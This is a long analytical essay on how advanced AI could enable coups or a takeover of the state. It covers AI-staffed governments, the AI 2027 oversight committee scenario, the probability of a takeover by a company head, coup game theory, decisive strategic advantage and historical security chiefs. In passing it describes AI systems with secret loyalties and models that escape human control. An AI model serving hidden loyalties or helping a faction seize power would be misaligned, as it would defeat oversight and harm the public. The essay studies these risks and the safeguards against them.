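- A popular president puts AI systems throughout the government and insists that they give priority to presidential directives. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it.

Nobody in these examples has to be planning a coup when the systems are introduced. A later leader, or the same one in a crisis, could find that the people who used to object are gone. The resignations in the third example would help the president, since AI systems could fill the empty posts. AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person or group.

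A partly automated army could be enough for a coup. Plotters have often succeeded with a few battalions when they kept other forces from intervening. In 1979, for example, Chun controlled only a small part of the South Korean army. But robots that can replace soldiers would take time to build, and Forethought expects even a strongly motivated government to automate gradually. During that time, lawmakers and courts could insist on systems that refuse illegal orders. Such systems might be more reliable than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed.

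AI could also change the guardianship dilemma, in which a ruler depends on guards who might disobey. That dependence endangers the ruler but protects everyone else. Perfectly obedient AI guards would free the ruler from the fear of a coup and leave the public with less protection from the ruler. After taking power, the ruler could replace even close allies, so the people who helped could not count on keeping a share of power.

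### How many AI workers a project could have

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation has two steps. The number of AI systems a project can run at human speed is its total computing power divided by the computing power each one needs. Multiplying by the ratio of working hours converts this into human workers:

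equivalent workers = (total computing power ÷ computing power per AI system) × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, about 4.9 times the 1,800 or so that the average American worker works. Davidson and his co-authors round this ratio to 5. They suppose that an AI system might need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second to think as fast as a person, if it uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Their results imply a total of about 10²³ operations per second, with which a project could run between 1 million and 10 billion such systems. Multiplying by 5 to account for the longer hours gives a final range equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

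The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, entirely because of uncertainty about how much computing power one human-level system needs. About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. Davidson and his co-authors claim that such a project could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. Their claim is less certain at the low estimate, although each of those fields employs far fewer than 20 million people.

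The comparison could also understate what the systems could do. In one study the paper cites, exceptional workers produced about 25 times as much as the median worker, and AI systems might all work at that level. A project could also run fewer systems at higher speed. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops could do a month's thinking in a day. But research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments, so a billion AI researchers would develop fewer weapons than their number suggests.

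### The oversight committee in "AI 2027"

A project could give control to a committee instead of one person. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI systems escape human control and take over. In the other, OpenBrain finds that its best model has goals its developers did not intend, and slows down to build a safer one.

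The delay lets a Chinese competitor catch up, so the president negotiates with the other American companies. He uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to effectively shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The heads of the other companies could have sued, but they cooperate in return for a place in the new project.

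An Oversight Committee then takes charge. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the written rules for how the AI systems behave, and its orders take priority over those of individual leaders. Members can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI systems, so none of them can secretly ask the systems for help plotting against the others.

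Beria's colleagues feared him partly because he could eavesdrop on them and they had no way to do the same to him. Shared logs would remove that advantage, but they would also make it harder to organise against a member who was becoming too powerful, as Khrushchev did against Beria in 1953, because the plotters would have to manage without AI advice or let their target read it. Shared logs also would not stop the committee from acting together against everyone else.

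The members' disagreements matter most in the 2028 presidential election. The committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate, and its AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members decide to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because a dissatisfied member might otherwise tell the public. The public knows little about the committee. When voters ask who controls the AI systems, the vice-president says that a group of national security experts does. The opposition candidate wants Congress in charge, but the vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and goes on to win the election.

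Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this arrangement could last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand that it return control to democratic institutions. The members would then have to give up their power or use the AI systems to keep it. If they disagreed, one of them might alert Congress, which could act because neither side would have all the AI systems on its side. But ambitious members might buy off or remove the others, especially if a superintelligent adviser told them that the risk of failure was very low. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave both outcomes open and call their scenario a forecast rather than a recommendation.

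The committee would be safer than a single leader because anyone trying to seize power would have to win over or defeat the other members. But many of those members would answer to the same president, as in the American AI task force. The committee would also be the only body with access to the strongest systems, so if one faction took control of it, no other organisation would have comparable AI to oppose that faction.

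### How likely a takeover by a company head might be

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* considers a worse case than the team's earlier scenario. Team members put the probability of a company's chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, if humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself. Someone who thought an AI takeover had an even chance would halve these figures, to an overall probability of 1 to 10 per cent. The probability would be higher if it included takeovers by small groups.

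These figures are guesses, and the tenfold range shows how much the team members disagree. The accompanying story assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its head is hungry for power. It also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, while nobody else can check those goals with confidence. The AI Futures Project admits that these last two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who cannot check a system's goals may also be wrong about them.

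In the story, the government creates an oversight committee too late to have any effect. The chief executive gains the real power without having to overthrow anyone, while an elected president keeps the title and attends the ceremonies. Montesinos similarly held the real power in Peru's intelligence service while General Salazar was its official head.

A chief executive might be discouraged from trying to seize power because a loyal AI system would look the same as one that was using the executive and planned to take over later. The executive would be risking everything on loyalty that nobody could verify, like a ruler whose guard is strong enough to overthrow him. This risk would deter a cautious leader more than a reckless one.

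In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimated the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10 per cent over the next 30 years. This falls in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range but does not confirm that range, because Davidson's figure covers coups by politicians and generals as well as company heads, and a coup in one country need not produce a dictator of the world.

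### One Western project or several?

Combining Western countries' AI development in a single project risks concentrating power, but it might also reduce other dangers. Davidson and Hadshar compare combined and separate development in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

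Supporters of a single project expect it to reduce racing. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may release models before testing them properly, and a project without Western competitors could take more time. Davidson and Hadshar accept this but think the benefit could be modest. Governments could regulate several companies instead, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's products and want customers to trust their own.

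The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and therefore more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could slow a large project. China might also respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, which makes many advanced chips. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

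Security is probably the best argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and harder. Davidson and Hadshar think the US government could protect several companies well enough, although they say they are not security experts.

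Despite these possible benefits, a single project would concentrate power in several ways. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. In their later paper, Davidson and his co-authors add that outsiders might not know enough to inspect the project's models, and that the government and army would depend on one supplier. A hidden fault in its systems would then affect both.

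A well-designed project could limit some of this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly that shares its technology because of a rule lacks the commercial reason to continue that a company has when it shares to keep its customers, and it can stop once it is powerful enough to change the rule. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They stress their uncertainty, and think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

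Critics replied that the note underestimates the danger of having many projects. One compared each project that builds a very powerful AI to a draw from Bostrom's urn, in which a single bad ball could be catastrophic. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of creating an uncontrollable system, the total risk would be 5 per cent with one project and about 23 per cent with five (1 − 0.95⁵). The real increase would probably be smaller, because companies that use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. A single project might also be more dangerous than an average company if it were rushing to beat China. Still, the number of developers could matter even if none of them is unusually careless.

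Other critics pointed out that a thief needs to steal only one copy of a powerful model, so a group of companies that have one is only as secure as its weakest member. The more companies have such models, the more employees there are who could leak them. A common government standard would help secure the weakest company but would not reduce the number of employees who could leak a model.

Some critics thought a centralised project would slow progress, and pointed to research on nuclear fusion, where money went to one main approach for decades. Others assumed it would speed progress up, leaving less time to prepare at each stage. Another, practical objection was that a president might put someone in charge who did not understand or care about the risks.

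The main disagreement is about whether concentrated human power or AI systems with the wrong goals are the greater danger. The first matters only if people can control the AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from the second below 10 per cent, and say they have not modelled the trade-off in detail. Someone who thinks the second danger is much greater could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, but only if it would be safer. Since many of the effects could go either way, their caution seems more justified than confidence in either arrangement.

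### The assumptions at the end of 2026

No company has the commanding lead that most of these scenarios require. The leading companies are roughly level, as their separate advances in code-breaking suggest. The US government has gained influence over them without merging them.

The gap between the companies and everyone else fits the scenarios better. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November by the news site Axios, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. The difference is already visible in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

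Many employees at AI companies no longer believe that the companies can release frontier models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. Some people want the companies to keep the strongest models and offer outsiders products based on them. Forethought had predicted that safety concerns would keep the most powerful systems inside the companies. Keeping them there to protect the public would also give the companies' leaders an advantage over the public.

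Access inside the companies has not yet narrowed to a few leaders. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios, and some of them feared that executives would put profit before safety. Automation could remove people like them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

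Mills's sources also said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. That makes it less likely that a company head could rely on such systems to carry out a plan. But a reckless leader might try anyway, and models that nobody can control are dangerous in their own right.

The rough balance between companies could also end quickly. If automated research speeds up progress as much as Davidson thinks possible, a lead of a few months could become decisive. The public can compare only the models that companies release, so it might not notice that one company had moved far ahead.

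## Why the sole holder of a decisive capability is hard to oppose

An officer deciding whether to resist a coup has to guess what other officers will do. If enough of them resist, the coup fails and they are safe, but an officer who resists almost alone may be imprisoned or killed. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that these guesses largely decide the outcome, because officers back the side they expect to win. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

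Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book, contrasts this view of a coup with seeing it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. According to Singh, plotters need to convince the armed forces that almost everyone in uniform supports them and that any resistance is minor. Seizing the main radio station helps because every officer hears the same announcement and knows that the others have heard it too.

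According to Australian Outlook, plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. The officers then join to avoid defeat or a civil war, which makes the claim true. Singh calls this "making a fact". High-ranking plotters succeed more often than junior ones, probably because a general's announcement sounds like a decision of the whole army.

Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to appear in control. Part of the causation may run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can more easily appear in control. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the scene struggle to tell whether a coup will succeed, so they must rely heavily on appearances.

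### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose ten army units could resist a coup and four are enough to stop it. A unit that resists gains 1 if the resistance works and loses 4 if it fails, while a unit that stays out gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that resistance works, resisting pays only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, which means *p* > 4/(1 + 4) = 80 per cent.

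A commander who resists needs at least three of the other nine to do the same. If each of the nine independently has a 50 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that at least three will is 91 per cent, so the commander resists. If each has only a 30 per cent chance, that figure falls to 54 per cent and the commander does not resist. The decision changes when each one's chance is about 42 per cent. A modest fall in how likely commanders think the others are to resist can therefore end the resistance, even if all of them oppose the coup as much as before.

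The table shows how plotters could bring about such a change.

| Situation | Units able to resist | Units needed | Chance that each other unit resists | Chance of success required | Chance that enough others resist | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 91% | Resist |
| Secrecy | 10 | 4 | 30% | 80% | 54% | Stay out |
| Surveillance | 10 | 4 | 50% | 92% | 91% | Stay out |
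| Two early arrests | 8 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 77% | Stay out |
| New capability | 10 | 8 | 50% | 80% | 9% | Stay out |
| Decisive capability | 10 | More than 10 | Any | 80% | 0% | Stay out |

Secrecy lowers the chance that other units will resist. If only 60 per cent of them learn of the coup in time, and half of those act, each unit's chance of resisting is 30 per cent. Surveillance makes failed resistance more dangerous, because the plotters can find out who opposed them. If it triples the loss from 4 to 12, a commander needs a 12/13 chance of success (92 per cent) to justify resisting, so 91 per cent is no longer enough. Early arrests reduce the number of possible allies. If the plotters arrest two commanders and put their units out of action, each remaining commander has to find three allies among seven units instead of nine.

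A new weapon or tool could also raise the number of units needed to stop the coup. If it takes eight of the ten, a commander who gives each of the others an even chance of resisting has only a 9 per cent chance of finding enough allies. Resisting would make sense only if each of the others were about 82 per cent likely to join. The commanders could still win if all ten agreed to act and trusted one another, so the plotters have a strong reason to keep them from communicating. But if stopping the coup takes more than ten units, the plotters have a decisive capability, and the commanders would fail even if all ten resisted together.

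Opponents also need time to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would keep roughly their usual pace. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. At that speed, officers and legislators facing a new capability would have little time to learn what it could do, let alone agree on a response.

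Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the ten units are equally important and that the commanders decide independently. But a single broadcast can change what all the commanders expect, so a real army may shift more abruptly.

### Which units matter, and what happens afterwards

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, drops the assumption that units are equal and models a group's weight in a coup as depending on its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the seat of power. Extra numbers alone add nothing. Plotters who control the few units near the presidential palace may therefore not need to persuade the rest of the army until later. A security body in the capital is well placed to act before winning that wider support, because its staff may already guard the key buildings and people.

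Capozza also explains why about half of all coup attempts succeed. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of the strength of the governments they attack. The Cline Center's counts fit this pattern, with a success rate of 54 per cent. A country whose safeguards deter all but the most confident plotters could have very few coup attempts and still see half of them succeed.

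Fear of a purge makes undecided officers in Capozza's model move early instead of waiting to see who wins, because the winners punish the losers. A reputation for cruelty can help a plot, but only up to a point, since officers will not join a group they expect to turn on them next. Capozza concludes that terror protects a regime if it is selective but brings the regime down if it is indiscriminate. The model suggests that a captor does better by punishing a few known opponents than by frightening everyone.

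Opposition also becomes harder once a captor has survived a first challenge. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who will join a coup only if others do. If a government has survived an attempt, every officer knows that it is fairly strong and that the others know this too. They may then never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to stay out. The model allows other outcomes, so survival does not guarantee safety. But the same reasoning would protect someone who had just taken power, and it makes the first days the best time to resist.

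### When guards attack and when they stand aside

So far the discussion has assumed that someone with a powerful tool wants to seize the state. McMahon and Slantchev ask when a guard would want to. In their model, the guard's strength *S* is its competence multiplied by its resources, and the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. An outside threat of size *T*, foreign or domestic, has to be faced whoever is in charge. Full power is worth 1 to the guard and its present position is worth *b*, while attempting a coup costs *c*. The guard compares:

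- value of a coup = *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*
- value of loyalty = *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*)

The first fraction is the chance that the coup succeeds. The second is the chance of then defeating the outside threat, which the guard must do either way.

Seizing power is less attractive when there is a good chance of losing it to someone else soon afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev's charts show this with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30, a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4. For a guard with a strength of 4 facing the small threat, a coup is worth 0.34 and loyalty 0.20, so the guard attacks the ruler. Facing the large threat, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so the guard stays loyal.

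A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by choosing how much force to give the guard, although this sometimes leaves the guard too weak to defeat the enemy. A coup becomes possible when only the guard knows the size of the threat. A ruler who prepares for a large threat may supply enough force for a coup, and the guard will stage one if the threat is small.

A serious threat does not always keep soldiers loyal. In 2012 Mali's army overthrew the president during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. McMahon and Slantchev cite the case to show that a government's enemies outlast a coup. They are right about that, but it did not stop the soldiers from carrying out the coup.

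A decisive capability would remove much of this restraint. If the guard's strength rises from 4 to 100, a coup is worth 0.65 to the guard and loyalty 0.24, even under the large threat. The outside threat would have to reach about 147 before the guard preferred to stay loyal. In the model, the ruler can respond by giving the guard fewer resources, but that may not work here because some capabilities cannot be handed over in part. This stretches a model meant for ordinary armies, but a guard with nothing to fear from outsiders would still have less reason to protect the ruler.

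In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the guard can only attack the ruler or stay loyal. Paine adds the option of standing aside, which tempts competent soldiers because they can often keep their jobs under the next regime. In his model, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite. Paine's ruler therefore prefers competence only in narrow circumstances, while McMahon and Slantchev's ruler hires the most competent general available and limits the army's resources.

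Military units that stay in their barracks can help a captor at first, because they leave fewer forces to defeat. Later, the captor's own guards can endanger the captor by also standing aside when crowds fill the streets. AI systems that replaced those guards would remove this danger.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies a similar idea to the whole world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the book's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for "complete world domination". The holder could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

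Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes both in its definition. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. A disease that could kill 99 per cent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy that would never release it. This definition is more useful for studying capture, because the same tool can become decisive when a more ruthless person gains control of it.

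*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the usual argument that AI could provide such an advantage. In this argument, the leading power extends its lead by automating AI research and uses that lead to develop better weapons, until it can neutralise any rival quickly and with little harm to itself. It can then keep its lead indefinitely.

Pimpale also distinguishes public from covert capabilities. The holder of a public one, such as a nuclear arsenal, can win by threatening to use it. A covert one, such as a hidden swarm of armed drones, is useful only while it is secret, so the holder has to attack. In the example of the ten units, commanders who had not heard of the new tool would still think four units were enough, so they would resist and lose. A plotter with a covert capability would therefore gain from revealing it once opponents no longer had time to counter it.

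One historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, which came up in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book. Other participants replied that European diseases had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the invaders, wrongly expecting to benefit. If so, the conquest was partly a coordination problem too. Superior weapons made the Spaniards look like the winning side, and local allies made up most of their force.

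### Why an advantage might fail to be decisive

The holder might not know whether a capability is decisive before using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, and nobody knows how large the gap has to be. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar point about strategy. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realised this in time and moved their forces, they could have encircled the German army. A better strategist might have found a plan with better odds, but it could still have failed.

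This uncertainty makes people cautious. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people hesitate to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and that an AI system might not hesitate. The United States never used its atomic monopoly to impose terms on the Soviet Union. However, a plotter who expects to be arrested soon has less to lose than a government at peace.

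Uncertainty also discourages the people who might resist. In the example of the ten units, suppose commanders do not know whether a new tool has raised the number of units needed from four to eight. If they think there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that it has, resisting is no longer worthwhile. The holder of an untested capability can exploit this by bluffing, as the plotters in Singh's account do on the radio.

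The holder also needs people and equipment. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may require costly experiments and may not work well with existing forces. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a state that makes a breakthrough can fall behind if it doesn't build the technology into its operations. Weisiger adds that armies would quickly destroy each other's machines in battle, so factories would have to keep replacing them. A holder that wins in battle may still be unable to govern. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

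Needing other people's cooperation to use a decisive capability is a serious obstacle for a small group. Grace wrote that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its early atomic bombs, but that any small group involved would have found this hard. A pilot or a bomb assembler could have refused to take part. The obstacle is smaller for AI systems that can do their own staff work, although they would still need electricity and replacement parts.

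Rivals may also catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that military advantage is always relative. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that led its development might never gain a decisive military advantage.

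In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest share of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He therefore thought a decisive advantage would require a rapid change that took most of the world by surprise. Another participant objected that a group would not need to outproduce the whole economy if it could defeat or take over the right part of it, such as the main armies.

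An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could produce a sudden lead of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an explosion would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems, in which case no person or state would have the advantage. That risk is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but a loss of control would not make anyone else safer.

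The arguments about catching up mostly concern a lasting advantage over other countries, but a coup needs only a short one. Chun took control of the South Korean army in a single night. A lead that rivals could close within a year might still last long enough to seize a government, and the winner could then use the state's resources to defend it. Pimpale considers this separately for each technology, asking whether a rogue employee could succeed with a few hours' access to a powerful AI system, or a group of officers with a few days'.

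### Foreign states and nuclear weapons

Other countries might act before a rival gains a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may fear for their countries' survival and risk nuclear war to stop the rival. They could start with sabotage or cyberattacks on the leading AI project, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that even missile strikes on data centres are possible. Someone who captured such a project would inherit these enemies, much as the guard in McMahon and Slantchev's model inherits the ruler's enemies.

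Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any country could dominate all the others. Weisiger argues that hiding them is easier than finding them, and that a single successful strike could do intolerable damage, so no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear rival. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change that. An attacker would have to prevent retaliation, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building defences that could stop the surviving missiles.

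*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, even against a superintelligent opponent. Nobody has tested this, but the attacker's task is much harder because it would have to find almost every weapon, while the defender needs to keep only a few.

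Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people at hacking, but that existing protections, such as keeping critical systems off networks, would limit the damage. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography in 2026 make a large advantage in hacking more plausible than it was when Weisiger wrote. But those weaknesses alone would not let an attacker into a system with no outside connection.

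Even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous. Rendall and his co-authors warn that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming reward for being first encourages a reckless race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope if it were not first.

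Nuclear deterrence offers much less protection against a takeover at home than against a foreign attack. A foreign government may threaten to retaliate if its own territory is attacked, but it is unlikely to risk its cities to restore another country's parliament. A group trying to seize its own state would need to defeat or win over the domestic forces that could resist, but it would not need to find foreign submarines or stop incoming missiles. It might therefore succeed with a capability far too weak to dominate the world.

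## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards held

The table compares the seven cases by how someone gained or could gain control, who could resist, and what happened. South Korea has separate rows for Chun and Yoon.

| Case | Route to control | Powers used | Who could resist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1979–80 | The command's own head | Murder investigation, arrests, early news of plots; troops borrowed from friends | President, defence minister, loyal army units, American command | Took the army in one night and the presidency within ten months |
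| South Korea, 2024 | Head of government, with the command's chief | Planned arrests, inquiry into the election commission | National Assembly | Failed in about six hours; long prison sentences |
| Soviet Union, 1953 | Minister in lawful command; no proven plot | Secret police, Kremlin guards, files, eavesdropping | Party leaders, with the army's help | Arrested in under four months, then shot |
| FBI, 1924–72 | The bureau's own director | Files, wiretaps, secret campaigns, publicity | Presidents, attorneys general, Congress | Kept the post until death; reforms followed |
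| Peru, 1990–2000 | Adviser who ran the service behind its official head | Secret funds, bribes, recordings, army promotions | Army, Congress, courts, television | Almost ten years of control, then collapse within about ten weeks of one broadcast |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Lawful control; no capture | Sole possession of the bomb | Soviet army abroad; civilian commission and Congress at home | No terms imposed; ended by the Soviet test |
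| NSA, 2026 | Executive order; no evidence of capture | Secret tests, early access to models | AI companies, Congress, courts | Still developing |
| Single AI project (hypothetical) | Project head, head of state or senior official | Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Staff, rival developers, other parts of government | Unknown |

Only Chun and Montesinos gained control of most of a government, and Montesinos did so on behalf of a president. Hoover escaped supervision but did not gain power over the state. Beria's rivals arrested and executed him before his intentions became clear.

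### What recurs

Emergencies repeatedly widened these bodies' mandates. Park's murder put Chun in charge of the investigation, Stalin's death gave Beria a merged ministry, and fear of fascists and communists freed Hoover from the rule that confined the bureau to investigating illegal conduct. In 2026 the hacking abilities of AI models gave the NSA a new job. Yoon tried to create an emergency because he didn't have one. But an emergency alone is a poor warning sign, because governments tend to set up and enlarge security bodies in emergencies, and some of those bodies are never captured.

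Control over what other people know is a better sign. Chun was responsible for checking rumours about himself, Montesinos controlled what Fujimori heard from the army, and Hoover hid the records of burglaries from attorneys general. Someone in this position can delay the moment when others realise they need to act.

People who seize power also tend to remove the few who could respond, and to do so before anyone else understands what is happening. Chun's men arrested the army chief of staff first. Beria's rivals used the same method against him when they sent a general loyal to him away on an exercise. In South Korea in 2024, the conspirators planned to arrest party leaders, but enough legislators reached the assembly to vote down martial law. Hoover and Montesinos worked more slowly, through favours and promotions, and had less need to arrest people.

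### What separated success from failure

Control of the soldiers near the capital explains much of the difference between the cases. Chun and Montesinos both had friends commanding those soldiers, whereas Beria's own troops had no orders and faced a stronger army. Yoon's troops entered the parliament compound but withdrew soon after the vote, so having soldiers there was not enough.

Whether these men kept their positions also depended on other people's interests. Presidents found Hoover useful, and Montesinos's clients expected to fall with him. But Beria had frightened all his colleagues at once and given none of them a strong reason to keep him.

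There are too few cases to tell which of these differences was decisive. Beria might have won if he had managed to signal to the Kremlin guards on the afternoon of his arrest, and historians might now consider his victory the inevitable result of his control of the guards.

### Dramatic cases and ordinary security chiefs

These cases are a poor sample because they became famous for their drama. Chiefs who did their jobs and retired left little for historians to write about, so a list of famous cases makes capture look more common than it is. The list could also undercount captures, because a fully successful one might never come to light. We know Montesinos's methods in such detail only because he kept records and his bookkeeper took a tape.

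Other security chiefs who became rulers mostly took different routes. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB for fifteen years, but the Soviet party leadership chose him as general secretary in 1982. Vladimir Putin headed Russia's domestic security service for about a year before President Boris Yeltsin made him prime minister and then resigned in his favour. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had run Tunisia's military security and later its police, was prime minister in 1987 when he had doctors declare the president unfit to govern. Manuel Noriega rose through Panamanian military intelligence to command the armed forces, and ruled through a series of presidents until the United States invaded in 1989.

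The cases of Noriega and Ben Ali are the closest to Chun's. Those of Andropov and Putin show only the weaker claim that a security post can be a good place to start a political career. Knowing their colleagues' secrets may have helped them, but incumbent leaders also backed them.

Secret police are less common in dictatorships than their reputation suggests. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) studied 120 autocratic countries between 1951 and 2018 and found only 31 cases in which a ruler set up a secret police force. These forces tended to last once created, but they existed in less than a third of non-democratic country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

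Mehrl and colleagues then tested dozens of possible explanations with a statistical method that discards weak predictors. Secret police were more likely to appear where military spending was high, where the ruler had already concentrated power personally, and where organised movements opposed the system of government. Domestic coup attempts made no detectable difference. The results rest on only 31 cases, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Still, the link with personal rule is worrying because it suggests that rulers create these bodies where other members of the elite are already too weak to object.

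The data also give a rough sense of how many chiefs never took power. In 117 autocracies between 1946 and 2010, secret police existed in 1,512 country-years. If the average chief served five years, which is only a guess, about 300 people held such a post. Thirty captures among them would be a rate of one in ten, though the data do not record how many chiefs tried.

Coup attempts took place in about 6 per cent of country-years in those autocracies. After allowing for income, military spending and other factors, the estimated yearly risk was between 2.7 and 4.4 percentage points lower where a secret police force existed. This large difference is plausible, since informants can expose a plot while officers are still recruiting for it. But rulers with enough personal power to create a secret police might have faced fewer coups anyway. The figures are also of little use for studying capture, because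 they measure how well these forces protect rulers from coups in general and do not count a chief who rules from behind a president, as Montesinos partly did.

Secret police may also weaken the public's ability to resist. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) found in *Preventing Dissent* that dictatorships with secret police had fewer protests against the regime, which they attribute to better intelligence and citizens' fear. This would matter most after a capture, when protesters may be the only opposition left.

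### Counterbalancing: the best-studied safeguard

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has produced the most detailed evidence on dividing armed force among rival bodies. De Bruin (2021) describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records who commanded each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. In an interview in *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) points out that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had divided their forces and stayed in power. Such studies cannot show whether the division kept those rulers in power, so De Bruin also included rulers who fell.

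*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against a ruler who has armed forces outside the military's command, and combined statistics with sixteen case studies to find out why. One possible explanation is that plotters struggle to coordinate with officers from forces they rarely meet. The other is that members of a rival force fight because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. The case studies, twelve of failed coups and four of successful ones, gave much more support to the second explanation.

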